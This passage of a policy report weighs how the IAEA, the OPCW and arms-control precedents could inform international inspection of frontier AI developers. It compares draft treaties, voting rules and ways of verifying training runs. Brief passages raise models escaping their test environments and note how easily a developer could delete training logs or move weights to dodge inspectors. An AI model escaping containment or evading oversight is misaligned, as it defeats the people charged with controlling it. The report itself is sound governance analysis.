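The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a member request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory to settle a doubt about compliance. Members also promise never to help anyone make chemical weapons. If a member suspected that a government was using a developer's model to design nerve agents, it could in principle request an inspection of the developer's data centre. This is perhaps the closest thing to an existing international right to inspect a frontier developer, but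 the inspectors could look only for facts about chemical weapons. They would have to ignore other dangers, such as a model's ability to hack into power stations.

### What it would take to change them

Amending the IAEA Statute requires a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, where every member has a vote, and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members (some 120 of about 180) under their own constitutions. The IAEA has amended the Statute three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, each time to change the make-up of its Board of Governors. A further amendment to enlarge the board, approved in 1999, still lacked enough acceptances in 2025. Since that amendment has been pending for more than 25 years, governments are unlikely to agree quickly on one that allows inspection of one of the world's most valuable industries.

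A successful amendment would bind even the members that voted against it, but any member unwilling to accept it may leave the agency. If a majority adopted an AI mandate over American objections, the United States could lawfully leave the body that monitors the world's nuclear material. Gaining the mandate would not come close to justifying that loss, even for someone who thinks AI is the greater danger.

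The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder still to amend. An amendment needs votes from a majority of all members (97 of 193) and no votes against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Any single member, including Russia, Iran or the United States, could therefore block an AI amendment. A simpler procedure exists for technical changes to the annexes, but while it might be used to add a new nerve agent to a list, it could hardly be used to extend the convention to a new industry.

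However, OPCW members can expand the organisation's work without amending the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks as well as investigate whether attacks had happened, as Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) reported. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority and passed despite opposition from Syria, Russia and Iran. A similar vote could probably give the OPCW more work on AI tools that design chemicals, but not authority over hacking or loss of control, because members can decide only matters within the scope of the Convention.

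### What the OPCW's own experts recommend

Fifteen experts from 14 countries spent 2025 studying what AI means for the OPCW. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The experts think it could contribute to certification standards that prevent misuse in chemistry, and they want it to take part in wider discussions of AI rules. None of their 16 recommendations is to give the OPCW power over AI companies.

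The problem they describe is still one for inspectors. Making a nerve agent used to take years of practical experience, as well as chemicals and equipment whose purchase governments could monitor. AI tools can now suggest synthesis routes and reaction conditions. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers over the internet, can do some of the physical work, so the customer may never handle the chemicals. Monitoring purchases therefore catches only some of the warning signs, and more of them will be in software companies' records.

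The experts recommend that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI synthesis tools, paying special attention to those that do not check their users' identities, and try to make the companies aware of the risks. They also recommend a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual query patterns or anonymous access for sensitive queries. The report mentions stronger measures companies could adopt themselves, including identity checks, filters that block requests for prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before release. An OPCW-backed standard for these measures seems achievable, and a national regulator or private auditor could check compliance. Cloud laboratories are perhaps a better target for the OPCW's own inspectors than AI companies, because the laboratories handle chemicals at a known address.

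Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, goes further in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (2026). He points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results, and proposes requiring developers to submit their evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He also wants developers to have formal channels to institutions like the OPCW. A national law could require developers to submit their evaluations without changing the Convention. But the evaluations could include prompts that get a model to explain nerve agents, which would be useful to some of the OPCW's own member states. A developer should therefore probably share its methods and conclusions but keep the prompts and answers on its own premises.

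### How inspectors get in

Inspection at both the OPCW and the IAEA starts with paperwork. A new OPCW member declares its relevant chemicals and facilities within 30 days and updates the declaration every year. A plant that holds nuclear material lists the type, quantity, form and location of all of it (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors then visit to check that the declaration is true. They take measurements and samples, and they may leave cameras and seals behind. The OPCW gives its most systematic inspections to the most dangerous chemicals, which are on the Chemical Weapons Convention's first list.

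Routine visits mostly test what a state has chosen to declare. The IAEA has two ways of looking further.

- **The Additional Protocol**, a model agreement from 1997, obliges a state to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. More than 140 states have one in force, but it is voluntary.
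- **Special inspections** are available under the ordinary safeguards agreements when the agency finds a state's information inadequate, and they can extend to undeclared places. The state has to agree, although the Board of Governors can declare the inspection essential and urgent.

The OPCW's challenge inspection looks much stronger, because a single member that suspects a violation can start it. That member sends its request to the Director-General and to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of 41 states. The Director-General checks that the request meets the formal requirements and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of its members (31 states) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accused state must provide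 access but may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Afterwards, every OPCW member receives the inspection report, including an assessment of how well the state cooperated.

This reverses the usual burden, because the accused state's allies have to assemble a large majority to prevent an inspection. The rule is worth copying in any AI agreement, but the timetable is not, because the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. A chemical plant is hard to clean in four and a half days, but an engineer can delete a training log or move a model's weights in minutes.

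States also have some say in who inspects them. The IAEA designates inspectors only after consulting the state concerned, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced ones. The U.S. Code lets the President object to an individual OPCW inspector who would pose a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and bars courts from reviewing the objection. Nearly any competent AI inspector could pose an economic risk in this sense, because the job requires understanding a developer's methods. A state that rejected the best inspectors one at a time could leave an agency with full formal access but too little expertise to use it.

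The larger obstacle is the statute that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Convention. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, before the inspection can go ahead. The statute also requires a national office to authorise every OPCW inspection in the United States. Most importantly, the President may refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

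Article IX contains no such exemption. It protects unrelated secrets during an inspection but does not let a state refuse the inspection altogether. Congress therefore reserved a power that the treaty does not grant, even though the United States had already agreed to destroy its chemical weapons. It would surely want at least as much power to refuse inspections of frontier AI, which the American government treats as a strategic asset. To prevent each host state from writing its own exemption, an AI treaty would need to specify when a state may refuse an inspection and what happens next. For example, the treaty could allow other members to treat the developer's safety claims as unverified.

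### What happened when states cheated or refused

**Iraq, before 1991.** Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it on a site the IAEA had been visiting. The IAEA had missed the programme because its inspectors had too little access. They were checking a false declaration and rarely looked beyond it, even though the rules allowed special inspections. The Additional Protocol was created to widen their access. An AI inspectorate that checked only declared data centres and models would repeat the mistake.

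**North Korea, 1993.** The IAEA's expertise worked very well in this case. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA samples suggested it had done so more often, and American satellite pictures showed two undeclared sites that probably held the waste. The agency requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. Access failed first, then enforcement, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspection system at least gave other governments years of warning.

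Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the stockpile it declared. The declaration was incomplete and the attacks continued. OPCW investigators later attributed several to the Syrian air force, so expertise was less of a problem than access and enforcement. In April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation (analysed in The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*). Stricter measures failed in the Security Council because Russia supported Syria, according to *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024). That paper also says the OPCW can remove a member, but Article VIII of the Convention forbids this, so suspension is about as far as the organisation can go alone. Access was partial, and became much better only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

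In 2002 an exile group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, whose sanctions helped bring about the nuclear deal of 2015. As Wasil recounts, Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, and the deal took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

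IAEA inspectors had good access to Iran's declared sites while the nuclear deal lasted, and lost it because of decisions in Washington and Tehran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing of Iran, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observed that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings. The failure was mainly in enforcement. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened had the deal survived, which suggests that inspection can delay a crisis, but only while political support for it lasts.

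OPCW members have been able to request challenge inspections since 1997, but none is publicly known to have done so. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes a week after a chemical attack on Douma. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but again did not request a challenge inspection. Governments have therefore never tested whether the OPCW has the expertise and access to carry one out.

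States are understandably reluctant to request inspections, because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, makes the accused look innocent, and invites a request in return. The requesting state may also have to reveal how it got its information. All of these deterrents would apply to AI, where the US government would see a Chinese request to inspect an American developer as an attempt to steal American technology. An AI authority should therefore be able to start unscheduled inspections on its own evidence, without waiting for a government to make an accusation.

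Enforcement was weak in all three cases where inspectors found a violation and a government defied them. Both agencies ultimately rely on the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI inspectorate also relied on the Council, the two most important host states could each block any penalty against themselves.

### What reuse would gain and what it would cost

The best argument for using an existing agency is that it already has legal standing. The IAEA has legal capacity in the territory of every member. Its staff have the immunities they need to work independently, may not take instructions from governments, and must protect industrial secrets, as developers would demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW similar protections. Negotiating these terms for a new agency would take time, although negotiators could copy much of the wording.

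Nearly every state belongs to both agencies, including the United States and China, but members agreed to inspections of nuclear and chemical activities, not AI. Either agency would therefore need new permission from each host state. A large membership may also slow things down, because many governments with no frontier developers would have a say, and in the OPCW any of them could veto an amendment.

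Some of the inspectors' skills would transfer to AI. They know how to compare a declaration with what they find, protect evidence from tampering, interview nervous staff and write findings that will face scrutiny from hostile governments. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the OPCW also sends samples to a network of laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their designation. AI evaluators could face a similar test, perhaps having to find a known dangerous ability in a model.

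Either agency would have to bring in people from outside to test models, which is the central skill. The OPCW's experts recommend that it hire data scientists and software engineers just to use AI well in its own work, and they note that many of the important advances happen outside chemistry. Neither agency is large enough to have inspectors to spare. They could help most by lending specialists who can judge whether a model's answer about nerve agents or uranium would actually work. A national evaluation team could borrow a few of these specialists without changing a treaty, if it had a secure place for them to work.

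The governing bodies would fit badly too. The outgoing IAEA board designates new members partly for how advanced they are in atomic technology, which has little to do with AI. The board also spends much of its time on bitter disputes about Iran, and the OPCW has its own about Syria and Russia. An AI mandate would bring those disputes into AI inspection. It would also bring a dispute between the United States and China into nuclear inspection, which could damage the valuable work both agencies still do.

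The costs seem clearly larger than the gains. Using an existing agency saves work on immunities and procedures, which are the easy part, but would do little to secure consent or expertise. The sensible role for both agencies is advisory. The OPCW could help write standards for AI in chemistry and lend its specialists.

### Using the IAEA and copying it

Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" want a separate institution that resembles the IAEA, rather than inspections by the IAEA itself. According to Wasil, such proposals usually involve a body that sets safety standards, monitors compliance and spreads the benefits of AI, and some would have it track advanced chips the way the IAEA tracks uranium. The legal obstacles above do not apply to these proposals, since a new treaty can grant whatever powers its members accept. Their success depends instead on whether the IAEA's nuclear methods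 would work for AI.

Nuclear safeguards rest on a simple sum. For any period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 108 kg, they have to work out whether measurement error could explain the 2 kg gap. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors can judge the gap against a physical threshold.

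Comparing opening and closing stock can't detect the theft of a model, because a thief who copies its weights leaves the original in place. There is also no equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium. A model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, and a better technique can suddenly make the same weights more dangerous.

Chips are much more like uranium because they can be counted. Brundage thinks they would be easier to track than nuclear material, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines it needs. He contrasts this with the nine nuclear powers, but the comparison is not quite fair, because it sets chip suppliers against countries that already have weapons. The bottleneck will also matter less as China builds up its own chip industry. Still, he is probably right that an inspectorate could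 find the world's largest data centres.

Finding them is only part of the job, and Brundage calls the rest a "last mile" problem. Inspectors may be able to follow the ten largest data centres but struggle with the hundred largest, and they could easily miss a company switching off a safety feature that slowed its research. Nuclear diplomats want a long "breakout time", the period between a decision to build a bomb and having one. The Iran deal aimed for about a year, whereas a dangerous change in AI might take hours. Brundage suggests that AI systems could help with the auditing, but nobody yet knows how well that would work, and inspectors would first have to trust the auditing system.

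Krawec sets aside the argument over the institution and examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, asking whether each has an equivalent for AI. The agency compares what states report, what inspectors collect, and what it learns from other sources. A false statement in one of these is harder to sustain because it has to match the other two.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
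|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, refreshed twice a day and checked by analysts | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish incidents, details of adversarial tests and participation in outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of a plant's nuclear material | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

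The ratings mostly reflect how soon work could start on each option. The open-source database scores highly because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, but for the same reason it would contain only what companies and governments let become public. The hardware list scores low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. That is little reason to reject the list in a proposal to create such a body, and inspectors would probably learn more from it than from the other two options.

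A deeper problem with the nuclear analogy is that the countries that most need inspecting in AI are the leaders, and they need no help that an agency could withhold. The IAEA grew out of a bargain in which countries accepted checks in return for help with nuclear energy. If a country broke the rules, the agency could suspend the help and ask for its materials back. The NPT then let the leading powers keep their weapons while inspectors concentrated on everyone else. Wasil also doubts the analogy because atomic bombs had shown the world the danger before the IAEA existed, whereas experts still disagree about how and when advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

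The OPCW is a better model in this respect, although fewer people propose it. It inspects private industry even in the leading powers, including American chemical plants whose owners have trade secrets to protect. The United States accepted this because it wanted the same access to other countries' plants and had already decided to give up chemical weapons. Neither the United States nor China has decided to give up anything in AI, so an AI agency modeled on the OPCW would need a narrower bargain. It could perhaps be limited to preventing models from being stolen or escaping their test environments, since both governments have something to lose if either happens.

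## Creating a new international agency

A new treaty would avoid the amendment votes that are an obstacle at the IAEA and the OPCW. But its negotiators would have to settle everything those agencies settled decades ago, including who appoints the inspectors, who votes on a suspected breach and what happens to a state that breaks the rules.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible bodies into four types. A commission would build scientific agreement about the risks, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative would spread access to the technology, and a joint project would do safety research. Only the governance organisation would carry out inspections. Ho and colleagues expected it to have trouble attracting members and keeping its standards current, and thought monitoring across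 major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult. The later proposals try to get around these problems in different ways.

### Four designs for an inspectorate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases. National AI security institutes would first test the newest models, then share methods and results through an international network. Governments would turn the shared methods into common standards at their regular AI summits. In the fourth phase, the agency would check compliance remotely, for example by comparing a company's published safety policy with independent testers' findings. It would not try out visits to the largest data centres until the fifth phase, perhaps just to check a random sample of chips for tampering with the remote monitoring. Like the IAEA, the agency would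 also help its members use the technology, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

Belfield's penalty for non-compliance is a separate agreement on chips. Countries that make advanced AI chips, or the machines needed to produce them, would stop exporting chips to any state that failed the agency's checks, and would resume if it complied again. The threat is serious because a stockpile of chips is out of date within a few years. But it would hardly work on the United States, which is itself a supplier, and Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency. The penalty would therefore be strongest against countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but host little frontier AI. The second phase, cooperation between institutes, also weakened in 2026, when Washington blocked Britain's early access to American models for part of the year.

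*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agency to enforce a halt to frontier AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). That is slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research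 that makes training more efficient, and inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.

A halt makes the inspectors' main question easier to answer, because they have to establish how much computing a developer used but need not agree on whether the resulting model is dangerous. A halt also requires far more of the host states, which would have to give up the next generation of models.

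In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would let development continue unless it looked too risky. AI security institutes would set a computing threshold, test every model above it at intervals during training, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. Accredited private firms could audit security and governance, and an international body might inspect data centres. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

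The summary of this proposal gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions are weaker. The institutes decide whether a model is too dangerous, and each state is responsible for enforcing the pause. If the institutes judged an American model too dangerous, the American government would have to stop an American company. Scholefield and colleagues give no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the British institute found the risk unacceptable and the American one disagreed. Such disagreements seem likely, because Britain's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, and each institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models developed in its own country.

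Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model their organisation's dealings with industry on the OPCW and its monitoring on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which watches for nuclear explosions through a network of 337 facilities. Their network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would also visit when they saw an anomaly or a state asked. A sufficiently odd pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a good solution, because OPCW members have never dared to request a challenge inspection.

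The trigger would be hard to set, however. If the network watched 500 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each week, it would raise five false alarms a week, or 260 a year, and host states would soon tire of inspections that found nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibration, staffing and the terms of access for later work.

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
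|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Company policies, chip use, later the largest data centres | Chips, training runs above 10^22 FLOP, restricted research | Models above a threshold, security, governance, the supply of computing | Data centres and patterns of computing |
| Who supplies them | The agency; no appointment rule | The US and China for training runs; for challenge inspections, people whom both the inspected and the requesting state accept | AI security institutes, private auditors, possibly an international body | The organisation's own staff |
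| Who decides on a breach | The agency; no voting rule | The US and China, by consensus | The institutes; no voting rule | Not specified |
| What triggers a visit | Trial audits with random checks | A planned training run, or credible information about a suspected site | Crossing the threshold, then agreed intervals | An anomaly, a state's request or a routine schedule |
| What follows a breach | Loss of chip imports | Closer monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions; military action as a last resort | States pause development | Not specified |

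### Who gets a vote

Scher and colleagues give the agency an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. Both must approve any challenge inspection and any finding of a treaty violation. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres.

The draft partly remedies this apparently fatal flaw. Each of the two governments would run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services and everything the agency's technical staff received. If Chinese analysts concluded that an American company was training a banned model, Beijing would not need the Council's permission to respond. Any member could take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence, starting with sanctions and going as far as sabotage or air strikes, and the Council would review them afterwards. A government that vetoed an inspection would look suspicious, and the other could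 still act. This remedy is dangerous because it leaves two nuclear powers to settle a disputed finding by themselves. It also does little for other countries. Brazil, for example, would have no vote and no right to the full data, and it could hardly force the United States to do anything.

*Article III*, a closely related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the opposite rules. It describes an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats, and a conference of all members elects the other ten for two-year terms, spread across the world's regions. Neither the United States nor China has a veto. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, while appointing or removing the director-general takes two-thirds.

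The voting rule strongly affects how often inspectors get in. If all members of a 15-member council vote, a majority rule requires eight votes to send inspectors in. Under the OPCW's rule, stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the council, or 12 votes, so any four members could ensure that it went ahead. If approval required consensus, one member could stop the inspection.

A majority rule is better for detecting cheating, but more exposed to politics. In the November vote on Russia's AI resolution, UN members split into blocs even though the text gave nobody inspection rights, and governments would probably fight harder over an inspection. A rival bloc could send inspectors into American data centres month after month, which is one reason the United States would refuse to join. Scher and colleagues would limit this harassment by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in any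 one country.

The cap makes a different compromise possible. A two-member council could adopt the OPCW's default, so that an inspection went ahead unless both members voted to stop it. Each power could then inspect the other up to 20 times a year. This would remove the veto without exposing either country to a hostile majority. A determined state could still refuse to let inspectors in, as it could under any voting rule.

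Reserving seats for the permanent members of the Security Council would suit AI poorly, because it would include Russia, which is not a leader in the field, and leave out Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make essential chips or equipment. Reserving seats for states that host frontier developers or critical factories would make more sense. The list should be revised regularly, perhaps at the review conferences that Scher and colleagues schedule every three years. A host state would understandably demand a seat, but it should have no vote on whether inspectors visit its own sites.

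Taiwan's chip factories need a separate solution because many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join but only a small council to vote. They want broad membership because a halt in only a few countries would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries would give them perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. They keep the council small so that it can act quickly, which seems right for urgent technical decisions but much less so for decisions that bind everyone permanently.

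### Inspection by the rival power

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went further. The two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and each shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights.

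Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral mechanisms, while an organisation's own inspectors did the work in 47% of the multilateral ones. The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs an institution, because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The data only weakly support this conclusion, because they show which arrangements states chose but not whether those arrangements worked, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. Most AI inspections would also take place in two countries, which makes the organisational problem much smaller.

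The main advantage of mutual inspection is that each government trusts its own inspectors. China would probably accept the findings of Chinese engineers who had been inside an American company's data centre. The United States and China also have more qualified people than any new agency could hire quickly.

What these inspectors could learn would depend on whether they were allowed inside. At Votkinsk the Americans could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factory. Inspectors outside the fence of a data centre could measure its power use, heat and network traffic, which would give them some clues about what the chips were doing. Inspectors inside could also check the cables to confirm that the chips had only slow connections, without reading any code. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so chips on slow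 connections can answer users' questions but are of little use for large training runs. The check would fail if somebody invented a way to train well over slow connections, so the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on such methods.

Continuous presence matters because training can be fast. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours, and one a tenth of that size in a little over a day. Their draft gives a state 24 hours to admit a challenge team, so the team could arrive after the run had finished. Challenge inspections are therefore of little use at large declared sites, which need permanent monitoring. They work better at hidden sites, where the violation is the presence of the chips, which are much harder to remove than a file.

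The biggest problem with mutual inspection is the loss of secrets. Counting missiles reveals little about how to build one, but a developer seeking approval for a training run would have to open all its code and data to the agency's staff. American and Chinese inspectors would then check the code against a list of permitted techniques. The draft would limit this risk by supervising the staff, logging what they look at, and barring inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. But good engineers can remember the ideas they see, and the agency may not withhold from either government anything it receives.

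Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information but consider the risk worth taking. A leak would matter less under a halt, since nobody could lawfully use the ideas in a large training run, but it would matter a great deal if the treaty collapsed. Belfield would inspect less, limiting visits to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips. He recalls that American pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. His approach would protect secrets much better, but inspectors would learn little about the danger posed by the model trained on those chips.

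It is probably best for the rival powers to inspect chips, cables and buildings themselves, and for a neutral staff vetted by both to inspect code and models. Both governments would still have to trust the staff's conclusions about models, but they could check for hidden data centres themselves.

### Power over everyone else

An agency run by two countries would have extensive power over the others. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect for all members once the United States and China agree, while other members can only make recommendations. A university in India that wanted to train a model for a little over a week on 16 H100s would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and it could still face military action if it later started a banned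 project.

Many governments would find this intolerable. India refused to join the NPT partly because of its unequal terms, and then built its own nuclear weapons. A state that felt the same about an AI treaty could develop models in secret or refuse to join, and either would undermine the halt the two powers wanted.

Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects where power over AI already lies, and that it can admit more members. They also answer a related objection, that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, a far worse concentration of power. They would limit abuse by keeping the agency's powers narrow and its work transparent. The comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is a weaker defence of the two-member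 council, because other states could have some say over amendments without making superintelligence more likely.

A milder version of the objection applies to Belfield's chip agreement, which would also divide the world into countries that may buy advanced chips and countries that may not. He replies that American export controls already do this, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. That is a fair reply for countries under strict controls, but the agreement would be a new restriction for a country that can now buy chips freely.

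Any of these agencies should let an accused state contest a finding before people who did not make it. Scher and colleagues would require a state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is admirably fast. But the Council, on which only the United States and China sit, would then judge the explanation, even in a dispute between the United States and a small country.

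### How long it takes to start

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW started quickly, and the two bilateral treaties were not clearly faster.

| | First proposal or start of talks | Text agreed | First inspections | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953, Eisenhower's speech to the UN | October 1956 | Early 1960s | About 8 years |
| OPCW | April 1984, American draft treaty | January 1993 | June 1997 | 13 years |
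| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 | Under 7 years |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | March 1995 | Nearly 13 years |

The number of countries negotiating seems to have mattered less than relations between Washington and Moscow. The INF talks broke down in 1983 and succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Measuring only to the first inspection also understates how long it takes to build a full inspection system. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for comprehensive inspections came thirteen years after its founding, as Belfield notes.

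Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so between four and eight generations would appear in the time the IAEA took. Thresholds written into a treaty would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, which is about as long as the OPCW needed to get from signature to first inspection. By the time inspections began under a treaty with Scher and colleagues' thresholds, a model as capable as those the treaty was meant to ban might therefore no longer require approval. The director-general could lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, but both powers would have to confirm the change within thirty days.

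Proponents mainly answer the objection about delay by arguing that the early steps are useful on their own. Belfield's network of institutes can share tests long before an agency exists. Scher and colleagues describe starting with a joint declaration and research on verification, then adding secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiating limits. The parties would register the largest clusters on the day their treaty took effect and the rest within 120 days, although under an appendix the smallest clusters could wait until the second year.

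An AI agency could also save time by preparing for inspections before its treaty enters into force. Signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention set up a preparatory commission for the OPCW in 1993, which recruited and trained inspectors while governments were still ratifying the convention, so inspections could begin within weeks of its entry into force. An AI agency's inspectors could practise at the sites of companies that volunteered. This would shorten the last stage of the process but would not make governments sign any sooner.

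### Whether the United States and China would join

The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a statement the next day, the Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

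The incident channel resembles the secure communication that Scher and colleagues place in their second stage. The announcement did not commit either side to admitting inspectors, which would come at least one stage later. Still, such a channel gives officials who might one day negotiate inspections a reason to get to know each other, and a record of honest incident reports would make the next step easier.

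The United States would probably be harder to persuade than China. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would give up the American lead, and a country that is behind loses less by stopping. But they estimate that the lead is only about six months, and if they are right, the United States would be giving up less than its politicians tend to assume. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" applies more clearly to an agency in which other countries can outvote the United States than to a bilateral deal with reciprocal inspections, of the kind earlier Republican presidents signed with Moscow.

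China has its own reasons for caution. Belfield lists its general rivalry with the United States and its objections to American chip controls, and adds that the United States and its allies would worry about Chinese espionage. China presumably has the same worry about American inspectors. It would also be odd for China to join an agency whose main penalty is withholding chips that the United States already withholds.

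Fear could change these calculations. Scher and colleagues think that leaders who understood the danger would act, while Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only after concrete harm. The breaches of 2026 were harmful enough to alarm both companies and governments, but so far they have led only to discussion, and no inspectors have been appointed. Neither country therefore seems likely to join a halt, or an agency with majority voting, in the next few years. A narrower bilateral deal is more plausible, starting with notice of large training runs and a few reciprocal visits to data centres.

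Other countries could set up an agency without the United States and China, but it would have few frontier developers to inspect. It could still train inspectors and test methods at its members' own data centres. If the US and Chinese governments later wanted inspections quickly, they could copy a tested procedure and hire some experienced inspectors.

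## Having an international body audit national regulators

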